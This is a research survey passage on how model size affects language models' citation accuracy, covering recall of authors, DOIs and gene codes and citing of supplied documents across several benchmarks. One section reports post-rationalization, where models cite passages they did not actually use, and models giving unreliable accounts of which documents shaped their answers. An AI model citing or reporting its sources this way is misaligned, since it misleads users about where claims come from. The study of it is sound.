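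### Why author lists and identifiers are hard to recall

One reason is that training text repeats some details much more often than others. People mention a well-known paper's title and first author in blog posts, lectures and other papers, but they rarely list all the coauthors outside a bibliography. "Attention Is All You Need" has eight authors, but a model can learn only the first from the phrase "Vaswani et al."

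In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) checked 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1 by hand. Fifteen were completely right, 17 were fabricated, and 68 named a real paper but had some details wrong. In this last group, titles and first authors began to get more accurate at relatively low citation counts, but coauthors and journals were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations.

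Years showed no relation to citation counts. Niimi suggests that the model generates a plausible year from the topic, but the sample record in the request, dated 2023, may have influenced the answers. All four faulty references that Niimi compares with the real records give 2023 instead of the correct year.

An author list also contains several facts. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of recalling each name, independently of the others. It would get the full list right for 80% of papers with one author, but only 26% of papers with six (0.8⁶). With a 90% chance per name, it would get 53% of the six-author lists right. An increase from 50% to 60% per name would raise that share only from 1.6% to 4.7%, so a small model could get better at recalling names with little effect on its share of correct lists.

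The chance of getting a name right also varies with its position in the author list. When GPT-4o named at least one author correctly in *Dreaming Up Authors*, it missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. It could often identify author lists that it could not produce. For papers with at most two citations, it almost never produced the right authors, but it chose the right list from four options 79% of the time, after a correction for guessing.

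Identifiers are also hard to get right because little else in the reference helps to predict them. The words of a title relate to its topic and to each other, and a model that knows the topic can narrow down the year. Li measures this in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out a fact. Choosing one year out of 500 takes about nine bits, but only three if the topic leaves eight plausible years. By the same calculation, seven arbitrary digits take about 23 bits, and one wrong digit makes the identifier fail.

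Genes are a useful comparison because each has a meaningful symbol and an arbitrary number. For example, the gene for tumor protein p53 has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked models for both in *From memorization to generalization*. Accuracy for symbols rose from 79.5% with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 95.0% with the 70-billion-parameter version, but accuracy for numbers rose only from 0% to 2.0%.

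Frequency explains part of that gap, since the symbols appeared thousands of times more often than the numbers in biomedical papers. The codes in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, are as arbitrary as the gene numbers but appeared about nine times as often. Accuracy on these codes rose from 1.0% to 13.5% between the same two Llama models. A larger model can therefore learn a greater number of arbitrary codes if its training text repeats them often enough.

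Learning some codes does not help with others. After Pericharla and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on 600 Gene Ontology codes, it gave about 44% of them correctly. On 600 codes not included in this training, it gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

Models have the same difficulty with DOIs. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that had to supply the DOIs of 50 publications left 38 blank and got the other 12 wrong. Eight led nowhere and four led to other works. Search tools make the task much easier, because the model can copy the DOI instead of recalling it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that models with search gave the right DOI 75.5% of the time, close to their 80.6% for titles. An earlier study it cites found only 16–20% for DOIs.

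## How size affects citing documents supplied in the prompt

When the prompt includes the documents, a model only has to point to the right passages, without recalling a title, an author list or a DOI. Larger models usually do this better than smaller ones in the same family, but the gains are less consistent than for citing from memory. Some larger models answer more questions correctly but cite no better, and a few cite worse.

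In a typical test, a researcher gives the model a prompt containing a question and a set of numbered passages, and asks for an answer with citations. The model puts the numbers of the supporting passages after each statement. Because it writes the answer and the citations in one pass, nothing forces it to go back to the passage it used before choosing a number. It can answer wrongly, or answer correctly but cite passages that are irrelevant or don't fully support the answer.

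### Questions with known evidence

Buchmann and Gurevych's test, called CiteControl, separates these two kinds of failure. For every question, Buchmann and Gurevych knew which passages held the evidence, and they mixed these with irrelevant ones to make about twenty. They used four sets of questions:

- **RepliQA:** one passage contains the answer word for word.
- **BoolQ-M:** one passage settles a yes-or-no question. The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, so that models could not rely on memory.
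- **MuSiQue:** the answer depends on a chain of two to four facts, each in a different Wikipedia paragraph.
- **NeoQA:** the answer combines two invented news articles, for example to work out the time between two events.

The main score is citation recall. It counts only a model's first n + 1 citations, where n is the number of necessary passages, so citing every passage doesn't raise the score. The score covers only the questions that a model answered correctly, so each model is scored on a somewhat different set of questions.

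When one passage was enough to answer the question, every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95%. The smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters, scored 41% on RepliQA and 45% on BoolQ-M. On these questions, size makes a large difference up to about 3 billion parameters and almost none after that.

The other two sets leave more room for improvement.

| Model | MuSiQue: correct answers | MuSiQue: citation recall | NeoQA: correct answers | NeoQA: citation recall |
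|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 29.7% | 40.9% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.4% | 68.0% | 77.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 54.4% | 76.1% | 84.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 48.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 63.8% | 74.2% | 86.0% | 91.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 billion | 21.8% | 53.5% | 42.5% | 63.0% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 36.3% | 75.4% | 49.4% | 72.2% |
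| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.4% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 29.6% | 49.1% | 52.8% | 61.4% |

In the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Phi-4 families, the largest model in the table had higher citation recall than the smallest on both NeoQA and MuSiQue. But from 8 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 gained seven points in correct answers on NeoQA and less than one point in recall. On MuSiQue, it gained four points in correct answers and eight in recall. So for these two Qwen3 models, improvement in citing lagged behind improvement in answering on NeoQA but not on MuSiQue.

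The larger Llama model, by contrast, was worse than the smaller one at both answering and citing on MuSiQue, but it also came from a newer release, 3.3 rather than 3.1. The release may explain the drop, since Llama 3.3 70B also recalled references from memory less well than Llama 3.1 70B.

Average recall does not show how often a correct answer comes with all the necessary evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych also counted the correct answers that lacked at least one necessary passage. From those counts, about 3% of the correct MuSiQue answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had complete evidence, compared with 38% at 8 billion and 48% at 32 billion. The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 2025, reached about 70%. Size therefore helped a great deal, but about half of the correct answers from the largest Qwen3 model still had incomplete evidence.

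Most of these gaps come from citing too little. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed to give complete evidence on MuSiQue, 89% of the passages it cited were right, but it cited about one passage too few. Models most often omitted the early links in a chain. In the Kinshasa example, the report of the coup is easy to match to the answer because it contains the date, which the document identifying the capital lacks.

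A passage that states the answer may distract models from the other passages. On NeoQA, most models had higher recall when they had to calculate a time span that neither of the two articles stated than when one of the articles contained the answer.

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried choosing passages from the models' attention values, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised recall on MuSiQue from 49% to 68%. Combining attention with the model's own citations and the scores of two search programs raised it to 79%, close to the 81% the 8-billion-parameter model reached in the same way. This suggests that the larger Llama model had often located passages that it did not cite. However, the method had an advantage over the models because they set it to select one more passage than needed, so it could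 not make the models' most common mistake of citing too few.

### Long documents, images and video

A second large test found a clearer benefit from size, with some exceptions. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLongCite*, tested 28 vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The 2,280 questions fall into four groups:

- questions about one long document
- questions that combine several slides or articles
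- searches for one image or snippet among many
- questions about videos

Every page, image, video frame or text passage has a number that the model can cite. GPT-5.2 judged both the answers and the citations, and scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that citations improve steadily with size if the models belong to a "well-designed" family. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups, with each group weighted equally.

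| Family | Parameters | Answer correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 46.2 | 10.6 |
| | 7 billion | 54.6 | 29.6 |
| | 32 billion | 62.9 | 36.6 |
| | 72 billion | 63.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 52.9 | 31.4 |
| | 4 billion | 59.9 | 50.7 |
| | 8 billion | 62.9 | 53.6 |
| | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 69.5 | 56.6 |
| | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 72.5 | 67.7 |
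| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 61.1 | 35.5 |
| | 4 billion | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| | 9 billion | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| | 122 billion (10 billion active) | 76.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 | E4B (about 4 billion active) | 45.2 | 55.5 |
| | 26 billion (about 4 billion active) | 56.7 | 55.3 |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, the two families that Zhou and colleagues name in support of their conclusion, average citation F1 rises with each increase in model size. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model answered hardly better than the 32-billion-parameter model, but its citation F1 was 19 points higher.

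Gemma 4 is the clearest case of better answers without better citations. The larger model's answers scored 11.5 points higher on average, and its citations scored the same. On the video questions, answer correctness rose from 45.5 to 69.8 while citation F1 went from 65.0 to 65.3. In the Qwen3.5 family, answers improved by five points between 4 and 9 billion parameters, but citation F1 fell by two points. The qualification "well-designed" makes the researchers' conclusion hard to refute, because a family that breaks the pattern can always be called badly designed.

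Even the two Qwen families have exceptions within the four groups. On video, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model gave better answers than the 8-billion-parameter one (76.4 against 68.9), but its citation F1 was much lower (49.9 against 62.7). Most of the drop came from recall, which fell from 60.7 to 43.8, while precision fell only from 70.7 to 66.7. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model also cited video with lower recall than the 7-billion-parameter one (26.9 against 42.1), although its precision was higher. As on MuSiQue, the larger models mainly left out evidence they should have cited, and step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect on some other models. In searches for one image or snippet, citation F1 also fell between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, but this drop was smaller and came from both precision and recall.

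Newer training can also outweigh a large difference in size. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a higher citation F1 than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on three of the four groups, all except video.

In a harder version of the test, Zhou and colleagues combined 4 or 16 pages into one large image. The pages kept their own numbers, so the model had to work out which part of the image to cite. On one set of long documents, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model's citation F1 fell from 56.9 to 33.7 with 4 pages per image and 20.7 with 16. Its answer correctness fell much less, from 65.0 to 61.3 and then 54.8, so a model can read a page well enough to answer a question without being able to identify the page. The 7-billion-parameter model's citation F1 fell from 25.7 to 12.8 with 16 pages per image, so the larger model's lead shrank from 31 points to 8.

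### Marking the evidence on the page

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) required more exact citations. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, which average about 41 pages. The models received images of the pages and had to answer each question. For each piece of evidence, such as a paragraph or a table, they also had to give the page and the coordinates of a box around it.

To find out which evidence was essential, the researchers hid one piece at a time from a strong model. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they marked that piece as crucial. They then scored 20 models in three ways:

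- **Answer quality:** another model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, graded each answer from 0 to 5.
- **Evidence quality:** the same model graded how well the cited boxes supported the answer, and a program calculated the share of crucial evidence that the boxes covered.
- **Attributed accuracy:** a response passed if its answer earned at least 4 and its evidence either earned at least 4 or covered at least 60% of the crucial pieces.

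Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers averaged a grade of 86.1 out of 100, and 76.0% of its responses passed the attributed test. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus had almost the same average grade, 85.9, but only 17.5% of its responses passed. The gap in pass rates is too large to come from answer quality. However, subtracting a model's pass rate from its average grade does not give the share of correct answers with bad citations, because the two scores measure different things. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) measures this share more directly on the single-document questions, as the fraction of correct answers that lack appropriate evidence.

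Ma and colleagues sorted the failed responses and found that the weaker models rarely failed by drawing an imprecise box around the right evidence. Such boxes accounted for 1% to 5% of failures, depending on the model, while 35% to 52% came from citing the wrong page or the wrong element. In the rest, the answer itself was not good enough.

The results within families are mixed:

| Family | Parameters | Answer grade (out of 100) | Attributed accuracy |
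|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 61.2 | 7.5% |
| | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 62.2 | 8.2% |
| | 32 billion | 72.3 | 17.3% |
| | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 65.0 | 11.1% |
| | 27 billion | 75.6 | 17.3% |
| | 35 billion (3 billion active) | 76.4 | 10.7% |
| | 122 billion (10 billion active) | 73.6 | 14.8% |
| | 397 billion (17 billion active) | 76.5 | 18.3% |
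| Gemma 4 | 26 billion (4 billion active) | 48.4 | 6.2% |
| | 31 billion | 69.8 | 20.2% |

Attributed accuracy rose with total size in the Qwen3-VL family. The largest model scored five points higher than the second largest, although their answer grades were equal. However, the largest model was also the judge, and its scores may be biased towards its own responses. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 397-billion-parameter model did barely better than the 27-billion-parameter model on both attributed accuracy and answer grades.

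The number of active parameters, those a model uses at a time, may matter more for citing supplied documents than for working from memory. Two Qwen3.5 models had nearly equal answer grades, but attributed accuracy was 17.3% for the 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters at once, and 10.7% for the 35-billion-parameter model, which uses only 3 billion. The two Gemma 4 models differ in the same way, but their answer grades differ too. One possible reason is that a model stores facts across all its parameters, whereas finding a passage in the prompt depends on how much computation it can apply to each fragment of text. The evidence is limited, and *MMLongCite* reports a conflicting result. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a citation F1 ten points above that of the 9-billion-parameter model, although the two use about the same number of parameters at a time.

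Ma and colleagues also tested four of the Qwen models with much less material to search. For questions about a single document, they supplied only the pages that held the evidence, and answer grades rose by 2 to 5 points. For questions that came with several documents, only one of them relevant, they supplied just the relevant document. The grade then rose by 13.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model but by only 5.0 for the 32-billion-parameter one, which cut the gap between them from 14.3 points to 5.9. Much of the larger Qwen3-VL model's advantage on these questions therefore came from finding the right document. In the Qwen3.5 pair, the gap hardly changed, from 14.7 points to 13.5. The researchers did not report how supplying less material affected citations.

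### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

One proposed explanation for the uneven gains is that larger models retain more facts from training. A model that has memorized an answer can write it without using the supplied passages, then cite whichever passage looks suitable.

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this explanation in *CaLM*. They tested models from four families, giving them five documents per question that contained about 27%, 56% or 78% of the expected answers. Within a family, the smaller models usually improved by a larger proportion as this share rose. Hsu and colleagues concluded that smaller models depend more on what they read, and used small models to check larger ones. The small model receives only the documents that the large model cited, and the system accepts the large model's response if the small model reaches a similar answer.

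That experiment measured answers, not citations. It also used proportional gains, which favour weaker models. If better documents raise one model's accuracy from 20% to 30% and another's from 40% to 50%, both gain ten percentage points, but the proportional gain is 50% for the first and 25% for the second.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved passages to the prompt.) For example, a model that remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a passage that states this without having used it, and the citation looks the same as a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their experiment with Command R+, a model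 with 104 billion parameters, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, with the highest rate in a condition designed to provoke post-rationalization.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test the effect of size most directly in *Cited but Unused*. They had a model answer a question from five passages. Then they took a date or number from the answer, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again. A model that relies on the passages should now give the false value, while one that relies on memory should repeat the original. In one case, the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

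| Model | Claims from memory | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims that models made from memory rose with size, although the differences among the three largest models were within the margin of error. Size is not the only influence, since the Llama model made a larger share of its claims from memory than a Qwen model almost twice its size. The models cited claims from memory about as often as their other claims, so readers can't use missing citations to tell which claims came from memory.

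Part of the increase may reflect how much the larger models know. Abbas and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the same questions without any passages. After the passages changed, the model usually followed them, even when it knew the original answer. It kept to the original value in 13.2% of cases when it could produce that value unaided, compared with 2.9% when it could not.

The rates also rise as the false value becomes less plausible. With dates two to five years off, the rate was 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. With dates more than a century off, it was 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably good judgement. In about a quarter of its responses, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but also objected that the source looked wrong, which the smaller Qwen models almost never did. Abbas and colleagues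 counted these responses as following the passages.

Other experiments suggest that models sometimes cite a passage because its wording superficially resembles their answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, took four words from a model's answer, added them to a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The model switched citations like this for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. This shows that matching words can change which passage the model cites, but the model may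 still have taken its answer from the original passage. The study tested only one model size.

Research on the internal workings of a model is consistent with this pattern. Van Dort and Heuss, in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), altered individual components of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to see which affected its decision to cite. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, they found that citing runs in parallel with answering and follows shallow rules of thumb. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked models which document had mattered most to their decision, then removed the documents one at a time to check. It concluded that the models' reports were unreliable.

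This evidence does not make memory a good explanation for cases where citing fails to improve with size. If a model answers from memory and then adds a citation, the citation is still correct when the passage supports the statement, so answering from memory lowers citation accuracy only when the passages lack or contradict the claim. On MuSiQue, Buchmann and Gurevych found that models cited more completely on questions they could answer without documents, although they had expected memory to hurt citing. Those questions may also have been easier, and the effect varied between models on the one-passage sets.

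Citations can also fail to improve with size when models can hardly rely on memory. Qwen3's citations barely improved between 8 and 32 billion parameters on NeoQA, whose news articles are invented. Ma and colleagues discarded every question that the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model could answer without the documents, yet models still often answered correctly and marked the wrong evidence. For questions that need several passages, the failures in CiteControl suggest a simpler cause. Models may stop citing once they have cited the passage containing the answer.

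## How the choice of measure can create or hide the gap

Some of the disagreement about model size comes from how researchers score citations. The same models can rank in a different order when only passage length changes, or when the score covers a different set of answers.

### The length of the passages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four models 585 questions and requests about long documents, such as a request to summarise a government report. They divided each document into numbered passages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models always received the whole document, so only the passage length changed.

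Citing two long passages supplies more text than citing two short ones, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text. The models' ranking changed most with passage length among statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences. With two-sentence passages, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a citation F1 of 0.536, compared with 0.398 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and 0.393 for GPT-OSS with 120 billion. With four-sentence passages, both larger models scored higher (0.677 and 0.694) than the smallest (0.547). Someone who tested only two-sentence passages would conclude that the larger models cite worse.

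The table shows how much the result depends on which statements are counted. The two middle columns cover statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, and the two on the right cover statements with any amount of cited text. For the last column, the researchers used half of the questions to choose the best passage length for each question type, then tested those lengths on the other half.

| Model | 2-sentence passages | 16-sentence passages | 1-sentence passages, any amount | Best length, any amount |
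|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Across all amounts of cited text, the larger model in each family did better even with single-sentence passages. Choosing the best passage length widened the larger Llama model's lead but eliminated the larger GPT-OSS model's. Short passages therefore don't always put larger models at a disadvantage.

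The reversal also depends heavily on LongBench-Chat, a conversational set that is one of the four sets of questions. On that set, the small Llama model's score fell from 0.545 to 0.194 when the passages grew from two sentences to four. With two-sentence passages, the small model's lead over the larger Llama model shrinks from 0.14 to 0.05 when LongBench-Chat is left out. Even with all four sets, the 95% confidence interval for the larger model's score runs from 0.22 to 0.61, which includes the small model's score.

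Wang and colleagues propose that dividing text into short passages separates sentences that only make sense together. One sentence may name a person and the next may describe his relationship to someone using only "he", so neither sentence alone supports a claim about that relationship. They suggest that larger models draw on longer stretches of text and lose more when those stretches are divided.

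Part of the improvement with longer passages could come from the scoring. Precision is the share of cited passages that contain something relevant, and recall depends on whether all the cited text together supports the statement. Suppose a model cites 16 sentences in a row, and one of them fully supports the statement. If the passages are two sentences long, one of the eight is relevant, so precision is 12.5% and F1 is 22%. If the same 16 sentences form a single passage, precision and F1 are both 100%.

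The researchers reply that recall does not depend on where the text is divided into passages, yet it usually peaked at a moderate passage length and then declined. This shows that passage length affects more than how the scores are calculated. Among statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, recall peaked with two-sentence passages for the two smaller models, four-sentence passages for the larger Llama model and eight-sentence passages for the larger GPT-OSS model, as the proposed cause would predict. But much of the rise in F1 still came from precision, which for the largest model went from 0.31 with two-sentence passages to 0.85 with 16-sentence ones.

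The comparison also covers different statements at each passage length. To reach 16 cited sentences, a model must cite at least eight two-sentence passages but only one 16-sentence passage. The larger Llama model cited eight or more two-sentence passages for just 225 statements, which may have been unusually hard to support.

Wang and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. Because the models wrote answers and citations together, changing the passages could affect the reasoning, the choice of citations or both. A better test would keep the answers fixed and ask the models only to add citations. Answer correctness changed little, though, by between −2.3% and +4.4%, when the researchers switched from single sentences to the passage length that gave the best citations.

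### Which answers the score covers

In their CiteControl test, Buchmann and Gurevych scored citations mainly on correct answers, because no citation can support a wrong answer. A larger model usually answers more questions correctly, and the additional questions are probably harder. If harder questions are also harder to cite for, the larger model's citation score will understate how much its citing has improved.

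In an invented example, a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. A larger model answers the same 40 and 40 harder ones. The table shows how many of each model's correct answers have complete evidence.

| Questions | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easier questions | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| 40 harder questions | no correct answers | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All correct answers | 32 of 40 (80%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |

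The larger model cites better on the questions that both models answered, but its overall rate is lower.

Comparing citation accuracy only on questions that both models answered correctly would remove most of this problem. If the larger model cited better on those questions, a flat overall score would mean that harder questions were lowering its average. If it cited no better despite having room to improve, the flat score would reflect a real lack of improvement in citing. The questions that only the larger model answered correctly would need a separate score, because they give its users answers that they could not get from the smaller one.

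Buchmann and Gurevych's results show how badly this kind of selection can distort a comparison. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several passages, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a citation recall of 50.0% on its correct answers, compared with 40.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model answered only 1.1% of the questions correctly (about 27), while the larger one answered 29.7% correctly. Across all questions, their citation recall was almost equal, at 30.5% for the smaller model and 31.8% for the larger.

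Among larger models, the effect of the choice of measure varies. From the 20- to the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, recall on MuSiQue rose by 11 points when only correct answers were scored and by 15 points when all questions were. From the 8- to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose by about 8 points either way. Scoring all questions compares every model on the same set, but it again includes wrong answers that nothing could support, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone.

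### Floors and ceilings

A test can't show much improvement if the smaller model already does almost everything right. On RepliQA, where one passage contains the answer word for word, citation recall was 99.0% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 99.8% for the one with 32 billion. The gain is less than one point, although the share of correct answers with the wrong citation fell from 1.0% to 0.2%. The smaller model made only about 15 of these errors and the larger about 3, so neither change is strong evidence that the larger model cites better.

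The opposite problem occurs when a test is so hard, or its instructions so unclear, that every model scores near zero. In *Adaptive Question Answering*, Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024) gave models ambiguous questions along with labeled documents ("Document 1", for example) that supported different answers. When the prompt contained only the question and the documents, none of the models produced citations, so all scored zero. The researchers then told the models that the documents might conflict and showed them examples of answers with citations.

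Patel and Anand (2024), in *Factuality or Fiction?*, list the results for the three sizes of Llama 2 on one set of questions:

| Llama 2 | Citation accuracy, plain prompt | Citation accuracy, new prompt | At least one correct answer, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.0% | 34.4% | 62.3% |
| 13 billion | 0.0% | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| 70 billion | 0.0% | 48.3% | 74.1% |

Citation accuracy rises with model size under the new prompt, but size appears to make no difference under the plain one. The first increase is small and could amount to about two questions, since the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 93. Larger models may also be better at copying the format of an example, which would raise their scores even if they were no better at choosing a document.

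The format matters because the scoring program looked for an exact phrase, such as "According to Document 1 the answer is", followed by the answer. Patel and Anand tested two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the program gave both a citation accuracy of zero even with the new prompt. But when the researchers read 20 of the Claude model's responses to another set of questions, they found a citation accuracy of 55%, so the zero evidently reflected the model's wording more than its choice of documents.

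The dip in citation recall that Gao and colleagues found at the middle size of Llama 2 does not appear in these results. The two tests used different passages and prompts as well as different measures, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but a dip that appears in only one of the two tests is weak evidence that the middle-sized model is worse at citing.

### What the score divides by

A model's citation score can change with the number of citations it gives, even if its ability to recognise evidence stays the same. Suppose an answer needs four passages. A model that cites one of them has 100% precision and 25% recall. A model that cites all four plus two irrelevant passages has 67% precision and 100% recall. If a larger model cites more passages, a researcher who reports only precision may conclude that it cites worse.

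Buchmann and Gurevych found that, for most models, the first citation in an answer was more likely to be right than the last. Such a model could raise its precision by stopping earlier. Declining to answer can also raise precision. If 30 of a model's 100 references are good, its success rate is 30%. If it declines 50 of the requests that would have produced bad references, the rate doubles to 60%, but users still get 30 good references.

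*CondAmbigQA* shows the problems of both a low score and a changed denominator. In the first version, from February 2025, Li and colleagues tested models on 200 ambiguous questions, each with 20 passages from Wikipedia. The models had to identify the conditions under which each answer would be correct, then answer and cite the passages. The citation score was the share of the reference citations that a model gave. The smaller models scored 0.05–0.07, and the two larger ones, GPT-4o and GLM4-plus, scored 0.08–0.09. Li and colleagues concluded that greater size might not easily solve the problems with citing.

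That gain is tiny in absolute terms, but going from the middle of the lower range to the middle of the higher one is an increase of about 40%. The ranges also make the division look sharper than it was. The small models' scores ran from 0.036 for Mistral to 0.077 for Gemma 2, which nearly matched the larger models. With 200 questions and the variation that Li and colleagues report, each average has a standard error of about 0.01, so the small difference between Gemma 2 and the larger models could easily be chance.

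When the researchers supplied the correct conditions, the low scores of four of the five small models rose to about 0.19–0.21, a much larger gain than any from choosing a larger model. The models also came from several families, so they differed in training as well as size.

The results were very different in the published version, from November 2025. Li and colleagues expanded the test to 2,000 questions and divided the number of matching citations by the total number the model gave, so the score now measured precision. GPT-4o scored 0.875, GLM4-plus 0.441 and the small models 0.361 on average. Gemma 2 went from the best of the small models to the worst. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, had been second from last among them but now scored 0.558, ahead of GLM4-plus.

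The questions and the denominator changed together, so nobody can tell from these scores how much each contributed. The new measure does favour models that cite selectively. Qwen2.5 gave fewer answers than the reference on average, whereas GLM4-plus gave about one too many per question, probably with extra citations. GPT-4o had another advantage because it helped draft the reference citations. The annotators accepted its first drafts unchanged in 40% of cases, so its high score partly reflects agreement with its own drafts.

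GLM4 with 9 billion parameters and GLM4-plus, whose size is unpublished, come closest to a comparison within one family. GLM4-plus scored 0.441 for citations, 38% above GLM4's 0.320, and 0.420 for answers, 45% above GLM4's 0.290. On the published measure, citations improved nearly as much as answers.

### Why models in one family still differ

Developers rarely release models that differ only in size, and the sizes that researchers compare often come from different releases. Wang and colleagues, like Buchmann and Gurevych, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, so any difference between the two could come from the release rather than from size.

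Another difference comes from distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, often to make a small model more capable. The small model can learn the stronger model's citation format and habits without storing all the facts behind them. This could narrow the gap between sizes when models cite supplied documents but leave it wide when they cite from memory.

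Distillation can also make a model worse at a particular task. In the computer science test by Chen and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got about a third as many identifiers right as the original model of the same size. That difference is larger than most differences between model sizes in this literature.

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters or its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for each fragment of text, and it isn't obvious which to compare. GPT-OSS-120B has about six times as many total parameters as GPT-OSS-20B, but only about 5.1 billion active parameters, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller model. The difference in size is large if citing depends on total parameters, but small if it depends on active parameters, in which case similar citation scores would be no surprise.

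The Llama 2 models tested by Shaier and colleagues are a better match. They belong to one release, use all their parameters at once and were each trained on 2 trillion tokens. But a developer may tune each size differently after pre-training, so a difference between them may not be due to size alone.

### How far automatic judges agree with people

Checking whether a passage supports a statement takes time, so researchers often use a language model to do it. These models agree with human judges fairly well, though the level of agreement depends on the task and how researchers measure it.

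*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) studied clinical claims backed by word-for-word quotes. Two people checked 70 of the judge's ratings. The judge agreed with one of them on 91.4% and with the other on 88.6%, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (91.4%). In all 14 disagreements between the judge and either person, the judge gave the lower rating.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) also found a judge stricter than a person. Several judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims, and one of them, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the annotator considered supported. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini sorted citations in five ways. Its agreement with the majority view of three people ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

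Agreement was much lower in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which covered 45 sets of answers on 36 topics. GPT-4o and the human judges chose the same level of support 56% of the time when the judges worked from scratch. Agreement rose to 72% when the judges edited labels that a model had proposed, but seeing those labels may have influenced them. Most disagreements involved partial support. Another person who reviewed the disputed cases sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge, so the human judges made some of the errors.

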